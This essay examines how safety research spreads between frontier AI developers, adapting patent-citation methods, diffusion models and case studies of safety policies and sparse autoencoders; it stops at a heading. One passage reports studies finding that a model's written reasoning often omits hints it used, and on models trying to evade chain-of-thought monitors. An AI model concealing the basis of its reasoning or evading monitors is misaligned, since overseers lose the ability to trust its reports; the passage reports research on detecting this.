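Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, asked whether knowledge reaches people nearby more easily than people far away. A plain count of nearby citations cannot answer this. Semiconductor companies cluster in Silicon Valley, so a semiconductor patent from there will collect many local citations even if distance makes no difference to learning. The economists therefore had to estimate how many local citations to expect anyway:

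1. They chose a set of "originating" patents, which US universities and companies had obtained in 1975 and 1980.
2. They found the later patents that cited these, and separated out the cases in which an organisation cited itself.
3. They paired each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and almost the same application date that did not cite the originating patent.
4. They worked out what share of the citing patents came from the same place as the originating patent, and did the same for the controls.

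Let m equal 1 if a citing patent comes from the same place as the patent it cites, and 0 if it does not. The matching rate is the average of m over all N citations:

p = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Citations are localised if citing patents come from the same place as the patent they cite more often than controls do, by more than chance would produce. Jaffe and colleagues found this for countries, states and metropolitan areas, and most strongly for metropolitan areas. With self-citations left out, citing patents were roughly two to six times as likely as controls to come from the same metropolitan area. The effect faded as the patents aged.

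### Two objections to the patent evidence

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the controls were too unlike the citing patents. A broad technology class covers several industries, so a control may come from an industry concentrated elsewhere. The gap between citing patents and controls then partly reflects where industries are located. When they matched on much narrower subclasses, the effects for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, but the country effect remained.

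The original team replied that nobody had shown systematically that subclasses give closer matches. Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2013), in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, tried to resolve the dispute by measuring distances between inventors, because a test based on state lines treats Boston and New Haven as no closer than Boston and Los Angeles. With the broad controls, they found localised citations in more than 70% of 384 technology classes. With the narrow controls, they found them in about a third of 360 classes, and in more than a tenth the citations were more spread out than expected. Pooling all the classes can cancel out these opposite patterns, which may be why Thompson and Fox-Kean found nothing. I read this as evidence that coarse matching exaggerated the original result but did not create it.

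Narrow matching also shrinks the sample. Murata and colleagues started with 647,983 citing patents and found a broad control for 60.2% of them, but a narrow one for only 18.7%. That still left them enough data to work with.

The other objection is that patent examiners add many of the citations, and an inventor may never have heard of a patent that an examiner added. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, used records that mark examiners' citations and found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, looked at all US patents granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that differences between firms explained most of the variation in the share of citations that examiners added.

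*Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson, 2006) uses examiners' citations as the controls. Within the same patent, US inventors' citations were 25% more likely than examiners' citations to match the patent's state or metropolitan area. This comparison doesn't require matching patents by technology class, so it avoids the dispute over how narrow those classes should be.

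It still assumes that the inventor wrote the citations listed under the applicant's name, which is often wrong because patent attorneys add some of them. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at references in the body of the patent, where the applicant explains how the invention works. According to a survey of patent attorneys reported in the paper, these references are 19% to 44% more likely to come from the inventor than the applicant's citations on the front page are.

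### An invented example with safety papers

A researcher can adapt the method by replacing "same place" with "another frontier developer". The numbers in this example are invented. Developer A publishes a safety paper, and 40 later papers by other organisations cite it. Twelve of these (30%) come from other frontier developers. The researcher then finds 40 control papers on the same topic and from the same month that do not cite A's paper. Five of the controls (12.5%) come from other frontier developers, which leaves a gap of 17.5 percentage points.

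The gap shows that A's rivals appear among the citing papers 2.4 times as often as the topic and month would lead one to expect. It is therefore some evidence that A's paper reached them in particular, beyond their general interest in the subject. With so few papers, though, chance could account for much of it. Treating the two groups as independent samples, the 95% range for the gap runs from about zero to 35 points:

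17.5 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70 / 40 + 12.5 × 87.5 / 40) ≈ 17.5 ± 17.5

The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the 12 papers may come from one team at one company.

Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection also applies here. Suppose the topic is "training models to refuse dangerous requests". Many university papers on it use small models, while A's paper and the papers that build on it may need very large ones, which few organisations other than frontier developers can afford to train. If the researcher also matched on model size, perhaps 10 of the 40 controls would come from frontier developers, and the gap would fall to 5 points. Such controls would be hard to find. At the rates that Murata and colleagues report for patents, only about 24 of the 40 citing papers would have a broad control and about seven a narrow one. Seven papers are too few for statistics, so it would be better to read them.

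The gap also doesn't show that the rivals used A's method, that they gave A nothing in return, or that anyone's model became safer. A former employee of A might have brought the idea to a rival and cited the paper afterwards, or the rivals might have found the method on their own and cited A out of courtesy.

### From citing to using

Reviewers of academic papers ask for extra references, much as patent examiners add citations to patents, and authors cite famous work because readers expect it. The place of a citation in a paper helps show whether the author used the earlier work. A mention in a list of related work shows only that the author knows the earlier paper exists, while a statement in the methods section such as "we used this procedure" is much stronger evidence of use.

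Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a good test, because several rivals cited it for different purposes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022 as a method for making a model harmless without having people label harmful answers. The developer writes a list of principles, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements replace human comparisons in the later training.

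*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) credits Anthropic with the idea of training on a model's judgements and finds that it works about as well as training on human judgements. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) cites Constitutional AI as a predecessor, but argues that broad principles leave the model too much discretion and uses detailed rules instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek used the constitutional AI approach, with the model's own votes as feedback, and that this improved results on questions without a clear right answer.

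Google's researchers tested the idea, OpenAI's used it as a starting point for something different, and DeepSeek put it into a product, but a citation count would give each of these papers the same weight. On the four grades of adoption described earlier, only DeepSeek's statement clearly documents use in a released model. But the benefit DeepSeek reports is better answers in general, so the case is stronger evidence for the spread of a useful training method than for the spread of safety.

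OpenAI's case also shows why a researcher should not count only faithful copies. A company can learn a lot by working out where a rival's method falls short, and so avoid making the same mistake.

A more recent example involves a test method. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in questions and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using them (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only about a quarter of the time. Later that year, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments of this kind, including Anthropic's, but made the task harder so that the model had to work through the hint in writing (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). The model's reasoning then showed that it had used the hint.

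Here Google DeepMind openly used Anthropic's test in its research. We can't tell from this whether Google DeepMind runs the test before it releases a model. It is also unclear how much credit Anthropic deserves, because other researchers had planted hints in questions before 2025. Giving all the credit to the most recent paper in the chain would overstate Anthropic's influence on Google DeepMind.

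### What a collection of 1,178 papers can show

A researcher needs a list of safety papers to go beyond single cases. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compiles one covering January 2020 to March 2025, with papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers with terms such as "language model" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Of the 1,178 papers identified, 383 had an author at one of the companies and 795 came from the universities.

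Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' organisations. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers averaged about 78 citations and the universities' about 22. For safety and reliability work alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

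Corporate safety research therefore reaches many readers. These totals do not show how many readers work for a rival, because a citation from a student counts the same as one from another frontier developer. To run the matched comparison, a researcher would have to look up who wrote each citing paper. Some of the companies' advantage may also come from fame, which attracts citations whether or not the citing author learned anything.

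Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers, and 6% of the academic ones, dealt with what they call high-stakes areas, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. With so little published about harms that appear after release, rivals can learn little about them from papers. Companies study some of these harms, since they hold the records of how people use their products, but outsiders can't tell from the papers how much they have learned.

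The collection has gaps that limit its use for measuring spillovers. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they think they probably underestimated corporate influence as a result. The collection also omits xAI, the Chinese developers, and system cards, which are the reports that developers publish about the testing and safeguards of a particular model. Developers are most likely to say what they actually did in system cards, so a study of adoption would need to add them.

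### Research that stays inside the companies

Citations can trace only published work, and developers do not publish everything. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than a rival's.

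This shows that some research stays internal, but not how much, and the reasons are even less certain. A team may leave a result unpublished because writing it up takes weeks, because the result is a small improvement, or because publishing it would help people get around a safeguard. The newspaper's account also covers generative AI research in general, and a company may be more willing to publish safety papers.

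We can work out how unpublished research would change the invented example. Suppose that outside the frontier developers everybody publishes. Let a be the fraction of the developers' papers building on A's work that they publish, and b the fraction of their other papers on the topic that they publish. For each group, the odds are the number of papers from frontier developers divided by the number from everyone else. Unpublished work affects the ratio of these odds as follows:

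observed ratio = true ratio × a / b

The observed ratio in the example is (12/28) / (5/35) = 3. This is what different publication habits would imply:

| Published, of work building on A | Published, of other work | True developers' share, citing papers | True developers' share, controls | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 30% | 12.5% | 17.5 points |
| Half | Half | 46% | 22% | 24 points |
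| A third | Half | 56% | 22% | 34 points |
| All | A third | 30% | 30% | None |

If developers hold back both kinds of work equally, the observed gap is too small, although the ratio is still right. If they are more reluctant to publish work that builds on a rival's, perhaps because they don't want to draw attention to what they borrowed, the measure understates the flow by more. The last row shows the opposite result, which could happen if a company freely publishes improvements on a method that everyone already knows but keeps its own discoveries secret. A's paper would then seem to have reached its rivals especially well when it had not.

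I don't think the available evidence settles which of these is closest to the truth. The embargo that former employees describe at Google DeepMind would seem to affect original discoveries most, which points towards the last row. But a company that simply installs a rival's safeguard has nothing new to write a paper about.

Citation counts underestimate the total amount of learning between companies, because they miss every case in which a developer used a rival's work and published nothing. Unpublished research may spread less than published research, so it would be wrong to correct the count by assuming that both spread equally well. If a developer publishes four of its ten projects and its rivals benefit from all four, they may have benefited from none of the other six.

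An embargo also distorts matching by date. If A's rival finishes a paper in January and releases it in July, the researcher will compare it with papers that other people wrote months later, when more of them had heard of A's work. Matching by project start dates would avoid this, but companies seldom reveal them.

### Asking researchers what they learned

Surveys can detect learning that leaves no citation. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, asked inventors about two patents they had cited and a similar one they had not. The uncited patent served as a placebo. If inventors claimed to have learned as much from it as from the other two, their answers would be weak evidence that citations track learning. The inventors reported communicating with people they cited, but for about half of all citations they could recall no communication.

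For *Inventors and the Geographical Breadth of Knowledge Spillovers*, Giuri and Mariani (2007) surveyed the inventors of 6,750 European patents instead of starting from citations. They asked whether discussions, meetings and ideas from people at unaffiliated organisations had been important to the research. For 54.6% of the patents, the inventors had used no such contacts. For 14.9% they had used only contacts more than an hour's travel away, and for 4.8% only closer ones. Outside conversations mattered less often than the literature on spillovers might suggest, and being nearby mattered even less. The question did not exclude informal talks within a formal collaboration, so some contacts may have been part of a paid arrangement.

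Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi (2017), in *On the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations*, asked the inventors of 13,470 patents how important customers, suppliers, competitors and other firms had been as sources of knowledge, then compared the answers with the patents' citations to other firms' patents. Inventors who valued conferences, informal conversations or formal collaborations reported learning more from other firms, but their patents did not contain significantly more citations to those firms, so the citations missed some of this learning. Patents with more legal claims contained more citations even though their inventors had not reported learning more, so the citations also reflected legal caution.

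The errors were larger for knowledge from other firms than for knowledge from universities and public laboratories. That is a problem for a study of frontier developers, which is concerned with flow between firms. Roach and Cohen (2013) had already found in *Lens or Prism?* that patent citations capture written knowledge from public research but seem to miss private and contractual exchanges. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that references to journals and conference papers measured knowledge from public research better than references to patents did. Safety researchers mostly cite papers, so their citations may be a better guide than patent citations, at least to what they learn from published work.

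Surveys have their own weaknesses. People forget where they got an idea, and they differ in what they mean by "very important" or "fairly important". Giuri and Mariani dealt with the second problem by reducing the answers to whether the inventor had used a source at all. Employees of frontier developers might also be unwilling to say how much they owe to a rival, and with so few companies it would be hard to keep respondents anonymous.

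A survey of safety researchers could test how well citations track what teams learn from their rivals. The interviewer would ask each researcher about two rival papers that their team had cited and, as a placebo, one similar paper that it had not, without saying which was which. For each paper, the researcher would say when they first heard of the work, whether they heard of it from the paper or from a conversation, and what the team did differently afterwards. If researchers reported using the uncited papers as often as the cited ones, citations would be a poor guide to what their teams had learned. The interviewer could also ask about work that never led to a publication, which citation studies cannot cover.

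## Common causes and independent discovery

Citations and surveys can trace particular work from one developer to another. Often a researcher has neither, and knows only that several developers adopted the same practice within a year or two. The developers may have learned from each other, responded separately to the same law, or been alike from the start.

### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher who observes how people behave can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called the difficulty of doing so the reflection problem, and in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) he explains the name with the example of a person and their mirror image, which move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched,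 whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

Manski separates endogenous effects, in which people do something because others in their group do it, from correlated effects, in which they act alike because they are similar or face similar conditions. Learning from a rival is an endogenous effect, and responding to a law that binds everyone is a correlated one. Copying a rival to stay competitive is also endogenous, so a researcher who solved the reflection problem of telling these effects apart would still have to separate learning from rivalry.

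A simplified version of his model shows why more data may not help. Suppose that a developer's safety effort y depends on the group's average effort ȳ, on conditions c that all the developers face, and on something particular to the company, e, which averages zero across the group:

y = βȳ + c + e

Here β measures how strongly developers respond to each other. Averaging over the group gives:

ȳ = c / (1 − β)

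Average effort is 6 if developers ignore each other (β = 0) and c is 6, but also if β is 0.5 and c is 3. Each company differs from the average by e in both cases, so the two explanations give the same figure for every company. The difference still matters for policy, because a subsidy that raises c by 1 raises average effort by 1 if β is 0, but by 2 if β is 0.5, since each company then also responds to the others' increase.

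Manski found that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group. Group membership is uncertain even in an industry as small as frontier AI. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, might watch OpenAI, or it might pay more attention to other suppliers of business software.

### Two identical adoption curves

The same difficulty arises when a researcher follows companies over time. In this invented example, developers A and B gradually introduce a test for deception:

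| Months since A began | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's new models tested | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of B's new models tested | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Company B may be reading company A's reports and catching up three months later. Or an outside evaluator may have offered the test to A in January and to B in April, after which each company took equally long to build it into its work. B's curve follows A's in both cases, so knowing who went first doesn't show whether B learned from A.

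The histories differ in what would have happened if A had kept its reports secret, which nobody can observe directly. If B was learning from A, it would have had nothing to copy, but if the evaluator was responsible, B would have tested just as many models.

### Companies that were alike already

The evaluator influences both companies from outside. Companies can also behave alike because they share traits, and those traits may be why they are in contact. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another also live in the same surroundings.

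Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, or because he loves thrills, which is also why he and Joey became friends. Or both might be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

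They then prove that observational data cannot in general separate influence from hidden similarity unless the researcher makes strong assumptions. Applied to developers, the argument goes like this:

1. Let X be a trait that nobody has measured, such as how much a company's founders worry about catastrophe. It affects both whom the company talks to and which safeguards it adopts.
2. If A and B are in contact, their values of X are probably close.
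3. A's safeguards last year are a clue to A's X, and so to B's X.
4. B's X affects B's safeguards this year.

A's past behaviour therefore helps predict B's later behaviour even if neither company has influenced the other. Adjusting for what B did last year doesn't remove the problem.

One-sided ties can suggest influence where there is none. If B cites A but A never cites B, the reasoning goes, influence should run from A to B, and A's past should predict B's behaviour better than B's past predicts A's. Other researchers had applied this reasoning to friendships. Shalizi and Thomas tested it by simulating 400 people who had no influence on each other. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that suggests influence, when an unbiased test would have given about half. This false result can arise if the people named as friends differ systematically from the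 people who name them. Heavily cited AI developers surely differ from the companies that cite them, at least in size.

The opposite error is to mistake copying for the effect of a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people of two types made a choice at random and then kept copying their contacts, who were mostly of their own type. Type had no effect on the choice, but it came to predict the choice, and the association reversed later in the same run. Similarly, if companies with safety-minded founders adopt a practice more often, the cause might be copying among companies that know each other.

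The confounding disappears if the researcher can measure the traits responsible, but collecting such data is expensive, and knowing which traits to include is hard. Shalizi and Thomas also mention a study that used a comparison person who was just as similar but could not have had any influence. For B, the comparison could be a developer that resembles A but whose work B could not have seen. If that developer's safeguards predict B's as well as A's do, similarity is enough to explain the match between A's safeguards and B's. There may be no such developer among the few at the frontier.

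### How frontier safety policies spread

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR dates the first to September 2023, and twelve companies had one by early 2025.

| When | Company | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | METR introduced the idea earlier that year |
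| December 2023 | OpenAI (trial version) | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published days before the AI summit in Seoul |
| Mid-2024 | Naver, Magic | The Seoul commitments were in place |
| Early 2025, mostly February | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, NVIDIA, xAI (draft) | Deadline under the Seoul commitments |

The twelve policies have a lot in common. METR compared them on nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections, and eight give conditions for halting development. The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research.

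Several common causes could explain this even if the eleven companies did not learn from Anthropic. METR says it came up with the concept before any company had a policy. Two developers that each took the idea from METR would have similar policies even if they never read each other's. METR is not a developer, so taking the idea from it would not be a spillover between developers.

The Seoul commitments are the most likely common cause for the companies that published in 2025. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a frontier safety policy by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025, and four more joined later. Three of the twenty already had a policy, and nine of the other seventeen went on to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that signed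 but did not publish, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba did neither. Signing is therefore correlated with publishing, but hidden similarity could again explain this, because companies chose whether to sign and those that already meant to write a policy had little reason to refuse.

Regulation came too late to explain the first versions of developers' safety policies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September. The Code asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Drafts of the Code were public from November 2024, so companies may have anticipated it in some of the policies they published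 in February 2025. Both texts are more plausible as causes of later revisions.

A common cause can also carry knowledge between companies. The Seoul text includes a commitment to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with thresholds before governments and companies agreed on the text. If the drafters learned from those policies, Meta or Amazon may have learned from Anthropic through the text. Adjusting for the commitments as if they were only a confounder would remove that learning from the estimate, along with similarities that did not come from companies learning from each other.

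### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Political scientists face the same problem when a law spreads from one government to another. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, set out four mechanisms and tested them on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. This is what each mechanism would predict for companies:

| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | Does success elsewhere matter? |
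|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mainly companies with the staff to judge others' experience | As evidence builds up; the effect lasts | Yes |
| Competition | Companies that would gain customers by adopting, or lose few | When rivals' choices make it pay, and for as long as they do | Only commercial success |
| Imitation | Smaller companies that want to resemble a leader | Soon after the leader, and seldom later | No |
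| Coercion | Companies within the authority's reach | Around the date it sets | No |

Shipan and Volden found signs of all four mechanisms (learning, competition, imitation and coercion). A city's odds of adopting a restriction rose by 49% when the share of its state's population living under the same kind of restriction in other cities rose by ten percentage points, which they read as learning. Cities were less likely to adopt a restriction if nearby cities without it could take their business. A city was three times as likely to adopt one in a given year if its nearest larger neighbour already had, which they read as imitation. A state law that overrode local rules cut a city's odds of adoption by 94%.

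These figures come from examining one mechanism at a time. When they put all four into one model, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, because much of what had looked like copying the larger neighbour was a response to other cities in general. A study of AI developers that measured only one mechanism would risk the same error. They also repeated the analysis using other cities' actions from two years earlier. The effect of imitation nearly halved, while the effects of learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter, as the theory predicts.

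Coercion reduced adoption among cities, because a state restriction made a city's own restriction redundant or illegal. It should increase adoption among AI companies, since each company needs a policy to comply with the Seoul commitments, the Code and SB 53.

The measure of learning is also less convincing for AI. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe learning as being influenced by the success or failure of policies elsewhere. Shipan and Volden had no data on success in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn by how many people other cities' restrictions already covered. They justified this by noting that cities rarely repealed the restrictions and that health studies had found benefits. Frontier safety policies have no comparable record. When most of the companies published theirs, Anthropic's was 17 months old and there was little public evidence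 that it had prevented any harm.

For the group that published in early 2025, coercion fits the dates best, if the term can include holding companies to a public promise. Imitation is also plausible for the smaller companies, since having a policy had become a mark of a serious developer. Learning from results fits the dates worst, because there were so few results to learn from. Companies could still have learned how to write a policy, which is useful even before anyone knows whether the policy works. Twelve policies are far too few to separate these explanations statistically, whereas the model of US cities had more than 32,000 observations.

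### What the policies score

METR's comparison records whether an element appears in a policy. Stelling and colleagues graded how fully and firmly each of the same twelve policies commits the company. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, with "we may consider" earning less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

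They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched whichever of the twelve companies did best on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
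| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues write that low scores could reflect companies' choices, since somebody in the industry has already made each of the stronger commitments. But they add that a practice that works for one company might not work for another. They suggest that AI companies could improve governance by adopting existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal audits. Better risk analysis may instead require new methods, because nobody has yet developed any good enough to copy.

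On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top-scoring commitments came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). This could mean that the leaders have something to learn from these companies, or that companies with weaker models find it easy to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of one such company, G42, which came third with 24%.

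The peer ceiling probably overstates the missed opportunity. If two companies each fully met a different half of the criteria, both would score 50% and the ceiling would be 100%, even if neither had the resources to meet them all. The ceiling also takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it is more likely to include scores that are mistakenly high than scores that are mistakenly low.

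Even so, the gap is informative about spillovers. The policies are public, so secrecy cannot explain why a company at the median hasn't copied the text of the strongest commitments. It may not want to be bound by them, or it may lack the staff to carry them out.

By METR's count, all twelve policies include some kind of oversight, but seven scored zero for internal audit. The companies' policies share headings more than content. One would expect this if the Seoul commitments supplied the headings and each company filled them in independently, or if smaller companies imitated the leaders' documents. Learning what works should make the details converge as well.

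All of this concerns what companies state, which is the lowest of the four grades of adoption. Policies also change. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company weigh its risks against those its competitors already pose, which makes competition part of the policy.

### Sparse autoencoders in autumn 2023

Companies can also arrive at the same technique with no law or summit involved. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is doing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name these features, such as "text in Arabic" or "a DNA sequence". Safety researchers hope to use them to find signs of dangerous behaviour inside a model.

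In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier developers, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same kind of method on a very small language model. Three weeks is too little time to read a paper, repeat the research and write it up at length, so Anthropic's project must have begun before the first paper appeared.

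The teams appear to have taken the final step independently, but they had earlier public work in common, some of it Anthropic's own. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2022, examined how networks store more features than they have units and suggested this kind of decomposition as one way to recover them. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to do it, and Sharkey was later an author of the September 2023 paper. Neuroscientists had worked on the underlying mathematics since the 1990s.

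Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published research on sparse autoencoders in 2024. If we measured spillovers by citations, we would count one from Anthropic to each of them. But if Anthropic had published nothing in October, its rivals could still have read the outside team's September paper, so Anthropic's paper may not have given them the basic method any sooner. Its value to them would then be what it added, such as a much more detailed examination of the features and evidence that a leading developer took the method seriously. If the outside team had published nothing, rivals would have waited about three weeks longer. When two papers appear this close together, neither may save other companies much time, even if the method is valuable.

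### Timing, copied details and unrequested practices

Manski recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data without any assumptions, then seeing how much each assumption adds. Without assumptions, between zero and all eleven of the safety policies that came after Anthropic's may have been influenced by an earlier one. More detailed evidence can narrow this range.

Timing rules out some explanations, because a company cannot have taken an idea from a document that appeared after it had the idea. The useful date is when work began, not when the company published. OpenAI's policy came out three months after Anthropic's, but OpenAI had announced in October 2023 that it was developing one. It may have decided to write a policy before it saw Anthropic's and then borrowed some of the details.

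Shared details are better evidence of contact when they are arbitrary, because separate teams can easily make the same sensible choice but are unlikely to pick the same unusual number. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Google DeepMind's first version aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. OpenAI's trial version used a twofold increase.

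The shared unit and three-month interval suggest a common source, while the different multiples suggest that each company made its own calculation. The source may have been Anthropic's document, but METR or conversations between researchers could have supplied the same details. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of direct copying, because an adviser would be unlikely to recommend the same mistake to several companies. Similar wording is weaker evidence. By 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons both referred to helping people with a basic technical background, but that is an ordinary way to describe a novice.

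A researcher can also focus on practices that no law, summit or evaluator requested and that no shared contractor could have introduced. For example, Anthropic's policy gives a role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board of directors and receives reports on the company's models and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a clear equivalent. If a rival created a trust with similar powers, the Seoul commitments and SB 53 could not explain it, and learning or imitation would become much more likely. But a rival may have studied the trust and decided against creating one, so the lack of a clear equivalent when they scored the policies doesn't show that nothing passed between the companies.

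A study that leaves out the practices governments and evaluators ask for would have fewer common causes to worry about, but it could easily underestimate how much developers learn from each other. Governments and evaluators tend to ask for the practices that seem most useful, and companies have the most reason to learn those.

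## Separating learning from rivalry

Suppose a researcher has ruled out laws, evaluators and coincidence, and is confident that one developer's safety research changed what another did. The second developer may have learned from the research or reacted to it as a competitor. Economists who study commercial research have long faced this problem, since a company's rivals can both learn from its discoveries and lose customers because of them.

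### Two kinds of closeness

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published the best-known method in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*. It relies on the fact that companies with similar technology do not always sell similar products. If a company does better when others with similar technology do more research, even those that sell to different customers, it has probably learned from them. If it loses value when its competitors do more research, even those with different technology, it has probably lost customers to them.

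The underlying model has three firms. Firm 0 is the one under study. Firm T works on similar technology but sells to different customers. Firm M sells to the same customers but works on different technology. The firms make their choices in two stages:

1. Each firm decides how much to spend on research, r, which produces knowledge, k.
2. The firms compete on price or quantity, using the knowledge they now have.

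Firm 0's profit in the second stage, Π(k₀, k_M), rises with its own knowledge and falls with its competitor's. Its knowledge depends on its own research and on what it picks up from firm T, so k₀ = φ(r₀, r_T). In the first stage it therefore chooses r₀ to make its value as large as possible:

V₀ = Π(φ(r₀, r_T), k_M) − r₀

If firm T does more research, firm 0 gets more knowledge from the same budget, so its patents, productivity and value all rise. If firm M does more research, firm 0's profit falls, but φ does not change, so firm 0 can still invent as much as before with the same budget. In both cases, firm 0's own research spending could rise or fall. Knowledge from T might make further research more fruitful or make some of it unnecessary, and firm 0 might respond to M's progress by trying to keep up or by giving up.

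| Outcome for firm 0 | More research by technical neighbours | More research by product rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Rises | Falls |
| Patents, for a given research budget | Rise | No change |
| Productivity | Rises | No change |
| Research spending | Either way | Rises if firms respond by keeping up, falls if they give way |

Only market value can show how strong the rivalry is. The model predicts that rivalry has no effect on patents or productivity, however strong it is, and doesn't predict whether rivalry raises or lowers research spending.

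To apply the model, the economists needed a number for how close each pair of firms was. They listed the share of a firm's patents in each technology class, T, and compared the lists:

closeness(i, j) = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The numerator is the sum, across classes, of the product of the two firms' shares. The denominator is the product of the lengths of the two firms' share vectors. Closeness is therefore 1 for firms with identical shares and 0 for firms with no class in common. The same formula, applied to the share of each firm's sales in each industry, gives closeness in products.

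Each firm then has two spillover pools. The technical pool adds up every other firm's accumulated research, G, weighted by technical closeness, and the product pool weights the same research by product closeness:

technical pool of i = Σ technical closeness(i, j) × Gⱼ

product pool of i = Σ product closeness(i, j) × Gⱼ

### Results for American firms

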